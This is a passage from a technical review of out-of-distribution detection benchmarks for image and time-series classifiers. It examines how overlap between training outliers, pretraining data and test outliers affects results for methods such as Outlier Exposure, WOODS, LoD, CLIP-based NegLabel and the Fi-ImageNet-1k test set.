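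OE, with the same training outliers, scored 87.3% on cars, 93.3% on textures and 82.6% on flowers. This doesn't show that a separate outlier output is better in general, because Shah trained the network with that output from the ImageNet weights but fine-tuned the existing leaf classifier for OE at a lower learning rate. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found almost no difference between using a separate output and using OE.

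### Disjoint classes in OpenOOD v1.5

OD-test separates datasets, but two datasets can contain the same classes. OpenOOD v1.5 therefore applies its rule to classes. If $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}$, $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{tune}}$ and $\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}}$ are the classes of the training, tuning and test outliers, it requires

$$\mathcal{Y}_{\text{train}}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}}=\varnothing \quad\text{and}\quad \mathcal{Y}_{\text{tune}}\cap\mathcal{Y}_{\text{test}}=\varnothing.$$

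Version 1, from 2022, did not meet the first condition, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. It also reported results from a single training run per method, while version 1.5 averages three runs for everything except ImageNet-1K.

To build TIN-597, Zhang and colleagues removed the 200 classes in Tiny ImageNet from the 1,000 classes of ImageNet-1K. They then used WordNet to find and remove 203 more classes related to those in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100, which left 597. ImageNet-800 did not need the WordNet filtering.

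OpenOOD v1.5 supplies no training outliers for classifiers of all 1,000 ImageNet classes, citing the difficulty of avoiding overlap with its test sets. One of those test sets, SSB-hard, takes its 980 classes from the full ImageNet collection, which is also the obvious source of training outliers.

#### OE beside detectors trained without outliers

The next table compares OE with MSP and with a strong detector that trains without outliers. The strong detector varies by row because none did well everywhere.

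| In-distribution data | Test outliers | MSP | Strong detector without outliers | OE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Near | 88.0 | 92.7 (RotPred) | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Far | 90.7 | 96.7 (LogitNorm) | 96.0 |
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 80.3 | 81.1 (largest logit) | 88.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 77.8 | 85.7 (Generalized ODIN) | 81.4 |
| 200 ImageNet classes | Near | 83.3 | 83.7 (temperature scaling) | 84.8 |
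| 200 ImageNet classes | Far | 90.1 | 94.5 (NPOS) | 89.0 |

OE beat the strong detector on near outliers in every comparison, but the lead was large only with CIFAR-100, at about 7 points. It was always behind on far outliers, and with 200 ImageNet classes it did slightly worse on them than even MSP.

That near group consists of CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet, and OE's average AUROC of 88.3% could come from very different scores on the two. If OE scored 100%, the maximum, on Tiny ImageNet, it would need only 76.6% on CIFAR-10 to reach that average. Such a split is plausible, since the CIFAR-100 classifier in the original OE experiments scored 75.7% on CIFAR-10. Scoring 88.3% on both would give the same average, but OE would then be much better on CIFAR-10 and worse on Tiny ImageNet. Zhang and colleagues put the scores for individual test sets in an online spreadsheet, which is a better guide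 here than the group averages.

#### What links remain

Training outliers and a test set can still overlap in other ways when they have no class names in common. The table lists the main links that remain for each test set.

| Training outliers | Test outliers | Remaining link |
|---|---|---|
| TIN-597 | Tiny ImageNet | Both come from ImageNet |
| TIN-597 | CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 | None obvious |
| TIN-597 | MNIST and SVHN | None obvious |
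| TIN-597 | Textures and Places365 | Some pictures may show objects from the training classes |
| ImageNet-800 | SSB-hard | Both come from the full ImageNet collection, and some pictures may show objects from the training classes |
| ImageNet-800 | NINCO | None obvious, since its makers excluded ImageNet-1K objects |
| ImageNet-800 | Textures | Some pictures may show objects from the training classes |
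| ImageNet-800 | iNaturalist and OpenImage-O | A few pictures may show objects from the training classes |

Zhang and colleagues attribute OE's near-OOD result on CIFAR-100 to the link between TIN-597 and Tiny ImageNet. The two datasets share a source, so a network might learn to recognise the photographs' framing or traces of resizing as well as their content.

But the shared source doesn't guarantee a high score. Three other methods also trained on TIN-597. On near outliers for CIFAR-100, MCD scored 77.1%, UDG 78.0% and MixOE 81.0%, compared with 80.3% for MSP. If resemblance to Tiny ImageNet were enough, all three should have beaten MSP.

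Some class overlap also seems to remain. In their audit, Bitterwolf and colleagues found an ImageNet-1K object in 41.6% of the SSB-hard pictures they checked. When a classifier learns only 200 of those 1,000 classes, the other 800 are training outliers. If the objects were spread evenly over the 1,000 classes, about 33% of SSB-hard pictures would show an object the detector was trained to reject, and about 8% would show one it should accept. These figures are rough, but they make NINCO the more trustworthy of the two near test sets for judging OE.

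### Training on the test distribution on purpose

Some researchers reject the separation altogether. A deployed classifier receives a stream of unlabelled images, most of them familiar and some not, and its operators can save them at no cost. Katz-Samuels and colleagues proposed in 2022 to train detectors on such "wild" data. If a share $\pi$ of the stream consists of outliers, its distribution is

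$$P_{\text{wild}}=(1-\pi)\,P_{\text{in}}+\pi\,P_{\text{out}}.$$

*LoD* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for learning from wild data because it contains the outliers that occur in use. A separate outlier set takes work to collect and may not resemble them. If a camera keeps seeing the same unfamiliar objects, it is sensible to learn from them.

Nobody has labelled the outliers in the mixture, so WOODS, the method of Katz-Samuels and colleagues, trains the detector to accept as few wild images as possible while limiting false alarms on labelled in-distribution images. Suppose outliers make up a share $\pi=0.1$ of the wild images and the detector accepts 95% of in-distribution images. If it accepts a share $a$ of outliers, it accepts $0.9\times0.95+0.1a$ of the wild images. The first term is fixed at 85.5%, so the detector can lower the total only by rejecting more outliers.

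LoD solves the same problem by giving every wild image the label of an extra class and training a classifier on these together with the labelled images. The network learns this label easily for the outliers because it is correct. The familiar images in the mixture are deliberately mislabelled, so they conflict with the labelled data and have a higher average loss during training. A clustering algorithm splits the wild images into a high-loss and a low-loss group, and LoD trains its final detector with the low-loss group as outliers.

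#### How much the matching outliers help

In the standard version of this test, the wild mixture contains outliers from the dataset used for testing. A detector tested on SVHN, for instance, trains on a mixture of CIFAR images and SVHN digits. Geng and colleagues also ran a version that drew the mixture's outliers from 300K Random Images instead. The table shows the percentage of outliers that each detector accepted (FPR95), averaged across SVHN, Places, Textures and two versions of LSUN. CIFAR-10 is the in-distribution data and $\pi=0.1$ in both columns.

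| Detector | Mixture contains the test outlier set | Mixture contains 300K Random Images |
|---|---|---|
| OE | 7.4 | 56.5 |
| OE with the energy score | 8.5 | 40.2 |
| WOODS | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| SAL | 0.7 | 8.1 |
| LoD | 0.5 | 5.7 |

Every detector did much worse without the matching outliers, and LoD missed about twelve times as many test outliers. This comparison is probably the most direct measurement of how much source and class overlap together can improve results on the usual CIFAR tests.

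OE's result is harder to interpret because its accuracy on CIFAR-10 also fell, from 94.1% to 83.0%. OE treats the whole mixture as outliers, and 90% of the mixture was CIFAR-10 images. Yet Fukuda and Aizawa trained OE on a similar mixture and got an AUROC of 95.6%, compared with 87.5% here. So the 49-point difference for OE reflects this training setup as well as the change of outliers. The accuracy of WOODS, SAL and LoD hardly changed, so their results are easier to interpret.

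How WOODS compares with other methods also depends on the column. KNN+, which flags images far from their nearest neighbours in the training data and is trained without outliers, accepted 10.3% of outliers on the same five test sets. WOODS beats it by 6.5 points with matching outliers but by only 0.5 points without them. A results table with the first WOODS figure next to the KNN+ figure would compare a detector trained on outliers from the test distribution with one that wasn't. Comparing wild-data methods with one another is fair if they all use the same mixture.

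In another test, which Geng and colleagues describe as using unseen outliers, the mixture contains cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures and the test set contains resized ones, or the reverse. LoD accepted 23.5% of the resized pictures and 9.7% of the cropped ones. Both versions come from Tiny ImageNet, so this tests a new format more than new outliers.

#### When matching outliers aren't enough

Training on the same classes that supply the test outliers doesn't always make detection easy. In a harder test, Geng and colleagues used 20 Tiny ImageNet classes as in-distribution data and the other 180 as outliers, with most of the outlier images from those 180 classes in the mixture. LoD accepted 47.6% of test outliers when $\pi=0.1$ and 45.2% when $\pi=0.9$. On a similar split of CIFAR-10, with six in-distribution classes and four outlier classes, it accepted only 2.6% when $\pi=0.1$. The effect of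 class overlap therefore depends heavily on how hard the classes are to tell apart.

Shah's apple-leaf experiment trained WOODS with outliers that differed from the test outliers. The training mixture was about half leaves and half ImageNet-O pictures, and WOODS wrongly accepted 60% of textures, 85% of flowers and 86% of cars. These error rates are far worse than the 9.8% above, but training was unstable in early runs, when the penalty for wild images grew until it dominated the objective and accuracy fell by 20%. Shah had to cap the penalty, which the original method doesn't do, so a better-tuned version might make fewer errors.

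### Far outliers for near tests, and the reverse

Even when training and test outliers come from separate classes, they can differ from the in-distribution data in the same way. *Learning Hyperspherical Time-Frequency Representations for Time-Series Out-of-Distribution Detection* uses a stricter protocol that also prevents this. It covers 158 time-series datasets, including recordings of heart activity, motion and sound. Each dataset serves in turn as the in-distribution data, and the others serve as outliers.

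Near outliers come from the same kind of measurement as the detector's in-distribution data, and far outliers come from a different kind. For a detector trained on one set of heart traces, other heart traces are near and sound recordings are far. When the researchers test on near outliers, they use only far outliers in training, and vice versa.

The detector, HyperTF, places the signals of each class close together in feature space and uses training outliers to push other signals away. The table shows the percentage of test outliers it accepted. Each example contains one signal in the UCR datasets and several in the UEA datasets. The last column adds MixOE, which blends examples to make the training outliers more varied.

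| Datasets | Training outliers | Test outliers | Without training outliers | With training outliers | With MixOE added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCR | Far | Near | 12.9 | 12.6 | 12.5 |
| UCR | Near | Far | 2.1 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| UEA | Far | Near | 6.1 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| UEA | Near | Far | 3.3 | 4.2 | 3.0 |

The gains are small, and in one case training on the outliers made detection slightly worse until the researchers added blended examples. The near outliers available for training were fewer and less varied than the far ones, which might explain the drop better than the mismatch does.

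Standard OE did worse than HyperTF under this protocol. On the UCR datasets, MSP accepted 67.0% of near outliers without OE and 72.6% with it. On the UEA datasets, OE raised the share from 62.5% to 76.1%. MSP was barely better than guessing on these data even without OE, so OE started with confidence scores that were of little use.

The experiment doesn't establish whether OE's large gains on images would shrink as much under the same rule. It has no run in which the training and test outliers are of the same type, so it can't show how much of the usual gain the separation removed. In earlier experiments, using photographs as training outliers greatly improved detection of digits and noise, which are different types of outlier.

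## Pretrained models that may already have seen the test outliers

Rules for keeping training and test outliers apart only work if the detector's training data is known. It often isn't when the detector is built on a model pretrained on web images. OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million pictures paired with text, and Meta trained DINOv2 on 142 million pictures without labels. Although nobody chose outliers for these models, their pretraining data may include the test outliers' classes or even the test pictures themselves.

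Seeing test outliers during pretraining differs from Outlier Exposure (OE) because pretraining doesn't label anything as an outlier. CLIP may have learned what a zebra looks like, but not that a zebra is an outlier for some later classifier. So pretraining exposure may not raise detection scores, and in some experiments it seems to lower them.

### Scoring an image against words

CLIP has one network for images and one for text, trained so that a picture and its caption get similar vectors. To classify a picture without further training ("zero-shot"), CLIP compares it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog". If $s_c$ is the cosine similarity between the picture and the phrase for class $c$, the class probability is

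$$p_c = \frac{e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{s_j/\tau}},$$

where the temperature $\tau$ is typically 0.01. The simplest zero-shot detector, maximum concept matching (MCM), flags pictures whose highest probability is low. This is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) with class names in place of a trained output layer.

Suppose the only classes are "cat" and "dog", and a photo of a fox has similarities of 0.22 and 0.24 with them. The gap of 0.02 becomes 2 after dividing by the temperature, so "dog" gets a probability of 0.88 and the fox looks familiar. A detector can avoid this mistake if it also has names for outliers. NegLabel, a method from 2024, scores a picture by the share of its total similarity that goes to in-distribution names:

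$$s(x)=\frac{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau}}{\sum_{c} e^{s_c/\tau}+\sum_{m} e^{\hat s_m/\tau}},$$

where $\hat s_m$ is the similarity to outlier name $m$. If "fox" is on the list with a similarity of 0.28, the score falls from 1 to 0.02. If the list has only "bridge", with a similarity of 0.15, the score stays above 0.999. The list therefore has to include something close to what the picture shows.

Researchers have found outlier names in several ways. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) used the class names of the outliers themselves, as Liznerski and colleagues describe. NegLabel takes words from WordNet and keeps those least similar to the in-distribution names. In *Envisioning Outlier Exposure by Large Language Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Cao, Zhong and colleagues (2024) introduce EOE, which prompts a language model for suggestions, such as categories that look like a horse.

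### When naming outliers amounts to class overlap

A detector given the names of the test outlier classes has complete class overlap with the test set, even though it never trains on an outlier picture. Cao and colleagues report such results only as a reference point, since a real detector wouldn't have the names. On scenes from Places, averaged over classifiers for birds, cars, food and pets, MCM accepted 2.71% of outliers, EOE accepted 0.17%, and a detector with the true names accepted 0.12%. These tests are too easy to show how much the true names help.

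Harder tests show a much larger effect. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) kept the NegLabel score fixed and changed only the list of names. One list came from WordNet, and another came from the language model GPT-5.4, which suggested 20 easily confused categories for each ImageNet-1K class. The table shows FPR95 (here, the percentage of outliers accepted), averaged over eight CLIP-type models. ImageNet-OOD is a manually checked set from the full ImageNet collection.

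| Test outliers | No outlier names (MCM) | WordNet names | Language model's names | Both lists | True class names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 41.8 | 1.2 | 40.4 | 5.2 | – |
| NINCO | 60.9 | 44.9 | 50.4 | 40.7 | 5.3 |
| ImageNet-OOD | 65.7 | 66.3 | 55.5 | 53.6 | 17.0 |
| SSB-hard | 78.2 | 62.3 | 61.8 | 57.6 | 22.9 |
| Textures | 55.3 | 66.4 | 72.4 | 67.9 | 7.5 |

WordNet names nearly solved the plant test, probably because WordNet contains many plant names. On Textures, every guessed list did worse than no list, while the true names cut the error to 7.5%. Part of the true-name lists' advantage comes from being short and containing nothing irrelevant, rather than from having the right words.

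NegLabel's word list is hard to classify. Like Tiny Images, it draws on WordNet, which includes the class names of test sets taken from ImageNet. A strict version of OpenOOD's rule against shared classes would exclude those names. But NegLabel picks its words without looking at the test set, and a deployed detector could use the same list. That makes the list a legitimate form of broad coverage, although NegLabel's 1.2% on plants is weak evidence of how it would perform on outliers that WordNet covers less well.

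Adjusting the list to suit the test is harder to defend. EOE has separate prompts for far, near and fine-grained outliers, so the user has to know which kind to expect. On Places, Rozumnyi and colleagues measured an FPR95 of 54.4% with the near prompt and 66.9% with the fine-grained one. On their new test set, the near prompt did worse, with 83.4% against 70.2% for the fine-grained one. Choosing the prompt by its results on the test outliers would be tuning overlap.

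*Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) groups detectors by whether they use outlier images and whether they know outlier names. The distinction is useful because a paper can truthfully report that its detector saw no outlier images even if the detector had a list of outlier names.

### Zero-shot CLIP without outlier names

Liznerski and colleagues also tested CLIP on the task they had used for small outlier sets, where one class is normal and the others are anomalies. They used CLIP to compare each picture with two phrases, one naming the normal class, such as "a photo of a ship", and the other "a photo of something". The anomaly score was the probability of the second phrase. This detector needs no training pictures and no names for the anomalies. The table compares its AUROC with that of an ordinary two-class classifier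 trained from scratch on normal images and outliers.

| Dataset | Zero-shot CLIP | Classifier trained with outliers |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 98.5 | 96.1 |
| 30 ImageNet classes | 99.9 | 97.7 |
| Bird species | 97.1 | 84.1 |
| Textures | 90.2 | 73.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 89.0 | 86.4 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 98.4 |

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, CLIP's developers Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) report that CLIP read only 88% of MNIST digits correctly, fewer than a simple classifier working on raw pixels. They searched the pretraining data for similar pictures and found almost none, which is consistent with the low accuracy.

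On MNIST, the normal class is as unfamiliar to CLIP as the anomalies are, so we can't tell from the result which of the two matters. It therefore doesn't establish that CLIP detects only anomalies it has already seen. Fine-tuning CLIP with normal digits and outliers raised the AUROC to 96.0%.

Liznerski and colleagues themselves question whether such comparisons are sound, since the pretraining data may cover the anomalies and the detector may do worse on other data. They are partly reassured by Radford and colleagues' study of overlap, but that study measured classification accuracy rather than anomaly detection.

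### The exception in OpenOOD v1.5

In a footnote, Zhang and colleagues exempt CLIP and DINOv2 from OpenOOD v1.5's rules on training data because both were pretrained on large amounts of data. The benchmark provides no training outliers for ImageNet-1K, partly to keep test classes out of training. Yet it tests CLIP on the same test outliers as other models, even though CLIP was pretrained on uncurated web images.

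The exception is reasonable if the aim is to find out how well available models work, but it means that CLIP's score and an ordinary classifier's score measure different things. With networks of the same design, zero-shot CLIP did much better than an ImageNet-1K classifier on far outliers, but the comparison on near outliers was inconclusive. DINOv2, with a linear classifier trained on its features, did better on both. Zhang and colleagues did not test how much of either gain came from having seen similar pictures.

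### How much overlap researchers have measured

Nobody seems to have published a count of how many pictures or classes from the usual outlier test sets are in the pretraining data of CLIP or DINOv2. The closest measurement is by Radford and colleagues, who ran a duplicate detector on 35 datasets used to evaluate CLIP. They compared CLIP's accuracy on each whole dataset with its accuracy on the pictures that had no detected copy in the pretraining data.

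The median overlap was 2.2% and the average 3.2%. Nine datasets, including MNIST, had none. Overlap rarely changed overall accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points, and the largest estimated gain was 0.6 points, on a bird dataset with 12.1% overlap. The duplicate detector may have missed copies among the 400 million images, and it made false matches on CIFAR-100, where small, blurry images of birds and planes look alike.

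If test outlier sets have similar overlap, copied pictures alone can't raise AUROC by much. Suppose a detector has an AUROC of 90% on new outliers and 100% on copies. If 2.2% of the outliers were copies, its overall AUROC would rise by 0.22 points. At 21.5%, the highest overlap in the study, it would rise by only about 2.2 points.

This calculation covers copies but not different pictures of the same things. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) criticises the original analysis for assuming that the overlapping pictures have the same distribution as the rest of the test set. It reports that a subset of CLIP's pretraining data contains pictures similar to those in tests of natural changes in photographs, and suggests that these may explain CLIP's good accuracy on those tests. But the tests measure classification of familiar classes, not outlier detection.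 Some overlap with outlier classes seems almost certain, since 400 million web pictures must include plenty of beaches and house numbers.

Pretraining data appears to affect outlier detection. *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024) compared CLIP models with equal in-distribution accuracy. In three of five scenarios, models trained on OpenAI's data detected outliers better than those trained on LAION, a public web collection. This could be because OpenAI's data overlaps more with the test outliers, or simply because it is better data.

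#### Pretraining on the full ImageNet collection

The overlap is easier to see for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the full ImageNet collection. SSB-hard and ImageNet-OOD both take their images from it, so these models have probably trained on many of the test outliers, with their correct labels. Bitterwolf and colleagues found that models pretrained only on ImageNet-21K were the best outlier detectors.

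Results from Rozumnyi and colleagues allow a rough check of whether this overlap explains the advantage. The table compares a ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K with a vision transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, using the best of 21 detectors in each case.

| Test outliers | From ImageNet-21K? | FPR95, ImageNet-1K only | FPR95, ImageNet-21K pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SSB-hard | Yes | 73.1 | 49.9 |
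| ImageNet-OOD | Yes | 64.1 | 33.5 |
| OpenImage-O | No | 44.9 | 9.8 |
| iNaturalist plants | No | 31.4 | 1.5 |

The first two rows show the smallest relative improvement, but they should show the largest if the model did better because it had trained on the test pictures. This suggests that the benefit of ImageNet-21K comes mostly from better features and not from memorised test pictures. However, the networks also differ in design and the last two sets are easier to begin with, which could affect the comparison.

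### Outliers that resemble the pretraining data

In *Can Pre-trained Networks Detect Familiar Out-of-Distribution Data?*, Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of exposure more directly. They froze networks pretrained on ImageNet-1K and trained only a new final layer for CIFAR-10. The test outliers included held-out pictures from 30 ImageNet classes, so the networks had seen the classes in pretraining but not the pictures.

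One network was pretrained on ImageNet with labels, and the others (BYOL, SwAV and MoCo v2) on the same images by self-supervision, without labels. The table shows AUROC for two detectors. The second measures the distance from an image's pretrained features to its nearest neighbours among the CIFAR-10 training images, without using the CIFAR-10 classifier.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-100 outliers, MSP | ImageNet outliers, MSP | ImageNet outliers, nearest neighbours |
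|---|---|---|---|
| With labels | 88.3 | 95.8 | 100.0 |
| BYOL | 86.6 | 86.0 | 100.0 |
| SwAV | 85.0 | 81.1 | 100.0 |
| MoCo v2 | 84.8 | 69.4 | 100.0 |

The networks did about equally well on CIFAR-100 but differed by 26 points on the outliers from familiar classes. A CLIP network with a new final layer did even worse on those outliers, at 61.1%. Miyai and colleagues explain these results by how the features are arranged. Training with labels pulls the features of each class together, so the ImageNet outliers form tight groups away from the CIFAR-10 classes. Self-supervised features are more spread out, and some outliers fall in regions that the new classifier assigns to a CIFAR-10 class.

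The perfect nearest-neighbour scores may be partly due to image quality. The researchers enlarged CIFAR pictures from 32 to 224 pixels, which leaves them blurry, while the ImageNet pictures started out much larger. When the in-distribution data was Caltech-101, a set of ordinary photographs, the same detector still scored between 96.2% and 97.9% with these four networks. Pretrained features can therefore clearly separate familiar outliers if the detector uses them well, but exposure to those outliers during pretraining doesn't guarantee good detection by itself.

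### Fi-ImageNet-1k

The newest large test of pretrained models uses outliers from ImageNet-1K itself. Some ImageNet-1K validation pictures have wrong labels and show nothing from the 1,000 classes. ReImageNet, a 2026 project, relabelled all 50,000 validation pictures and left 2,597 without a class. Rozumnyi and colleagues then had two annotators independently examine each of these, using a description by GPT-5.4, reverse image search, the original label and lists of similar ImageNet classes. A third annotator joined them when they disagreed.

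They accepted a picture only if everyone agreed that it showed a specific thing outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes. That left 655 pictures of 522 kinds of thing. Another 962 turned out to show an ImageNet class, and 980 were too ambiguous to use. In 358 of the 655, the true subject is closely related to the original label, such as a tayra labelled as a weasel. Other labels are further off, such as "wool" for a cloudy sky.

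The main experiment combined eight supervised networks, including a DINOv2 model, with 21 detectors. EVA02-L, a large vision transformer and the most accurate of the eight, had an FPR95 of 65.0% with its best detector. The table compares this with results on some of the 11 older test sets, also using the best detector for each. The last column uses the small samples that Bitterwolf and colleagues cleaned in their audit.

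| Test outliers | Full set | Cleaned sample |
|---|---|---|
| iNaturalist plants | 1.2 | 0.5 |
| OpenImage-O | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Textures | 21.2 | 9.7 |
| SSB-hard | 33.1 | 24.0 |
| Species | 40.2 | 15.1 |
| ImageNet-1K-OOD | 48.2 | 35.7 |
| Average of all 11 older sets | 22.6 | 12.2 |
| Fi-ImageNet-1k | 65.0 | – |

The 11 full sets ranged from 1.2% to 48.2%. Sampling error is below 4 points for 655 pictures, which is too small to explain the gap. A larger model, DINOv3-7B, reached 64.4%, and none of 22 other classifiers did better. Picking the best detector on the test outliers is a form of tuning overlap, so even these figures slightly overstate how well the detectors work.

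#### Were the earlier scores inflated?

The gap in detector performance between the older test sets and Fi-ImageNet-1k doesn't show that the pretrained models had already seen the test outliers. Contamination had made detectors look worse on the older sets, so cleaning those sets widens the gap.

The new pictures are also harder by construction, because the people who labelled ImageNet had already mislabelled each one. Close relatives explain only part of the added difficulty. Averaged over the eight CLIP-type models, MCM accepted 83.1% of the close relatives and 75.6% of the other new pictures, compared with 60.9% of NINCO.

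The supervised classifiers were probably also trained on mislabeled pictures like these. The 655 pictures are 1.3% of the validation set, and the same rate in the training set would give around 17,000. A classifier may therefore accept a tayra as a weasel because it was trained on tayras labeled as weasels. By the density-ratio account, these pictures come from the in-distribution data, so an ideal detector for that data would have little basis for flagging them. But label errors in training can't fully explain the missed outliers, since the zero-shot models, which never trained on ImageNet's labels, had FPR95s of 71.8% to 87.0% without outlier names.

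A more worrying possibility is that detectors do well on older sets by detecting that the pictures come from another collection. Fi-ImageNet-1k removes most such cues. However, ImageNet-OOD also shares a source with ImageNet-1K, and EVA02-L accepted only 18.8% of it. EVA02-L was pretrained on ImageNet-21K, which probably included those pictures. The ResNet-50 was not trained on them, and it accepted 64.1% of ImageNet-OOD and 80.2% of Fi-ImageNet-1k. The gap between the two sets is 16 points for the ResNet-50 and 46 for EVA02-L. EVA02-L's larger gap could be due to pretraining exposure to ImageNet-OOD pictures, or to better features that help most with easier outliers.

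Comparing sets of outlier names gives the clearest measure of class overlap on these pictures. With names suggested by GPT-5.4, the eight CLIP-type models accepted 58.6% of the outliers on average. With the 522 correct names, they accepted 13.8%, and the best model accepted 6.0%. The models can recognise most of what the pictures show, but the detector needs the correct names. The benefit of knowing these names could be larger than the 45-point difference, because GPT-5.4 also described the pictures to the annotators, which may have made its suggestions fit this test unusually well.
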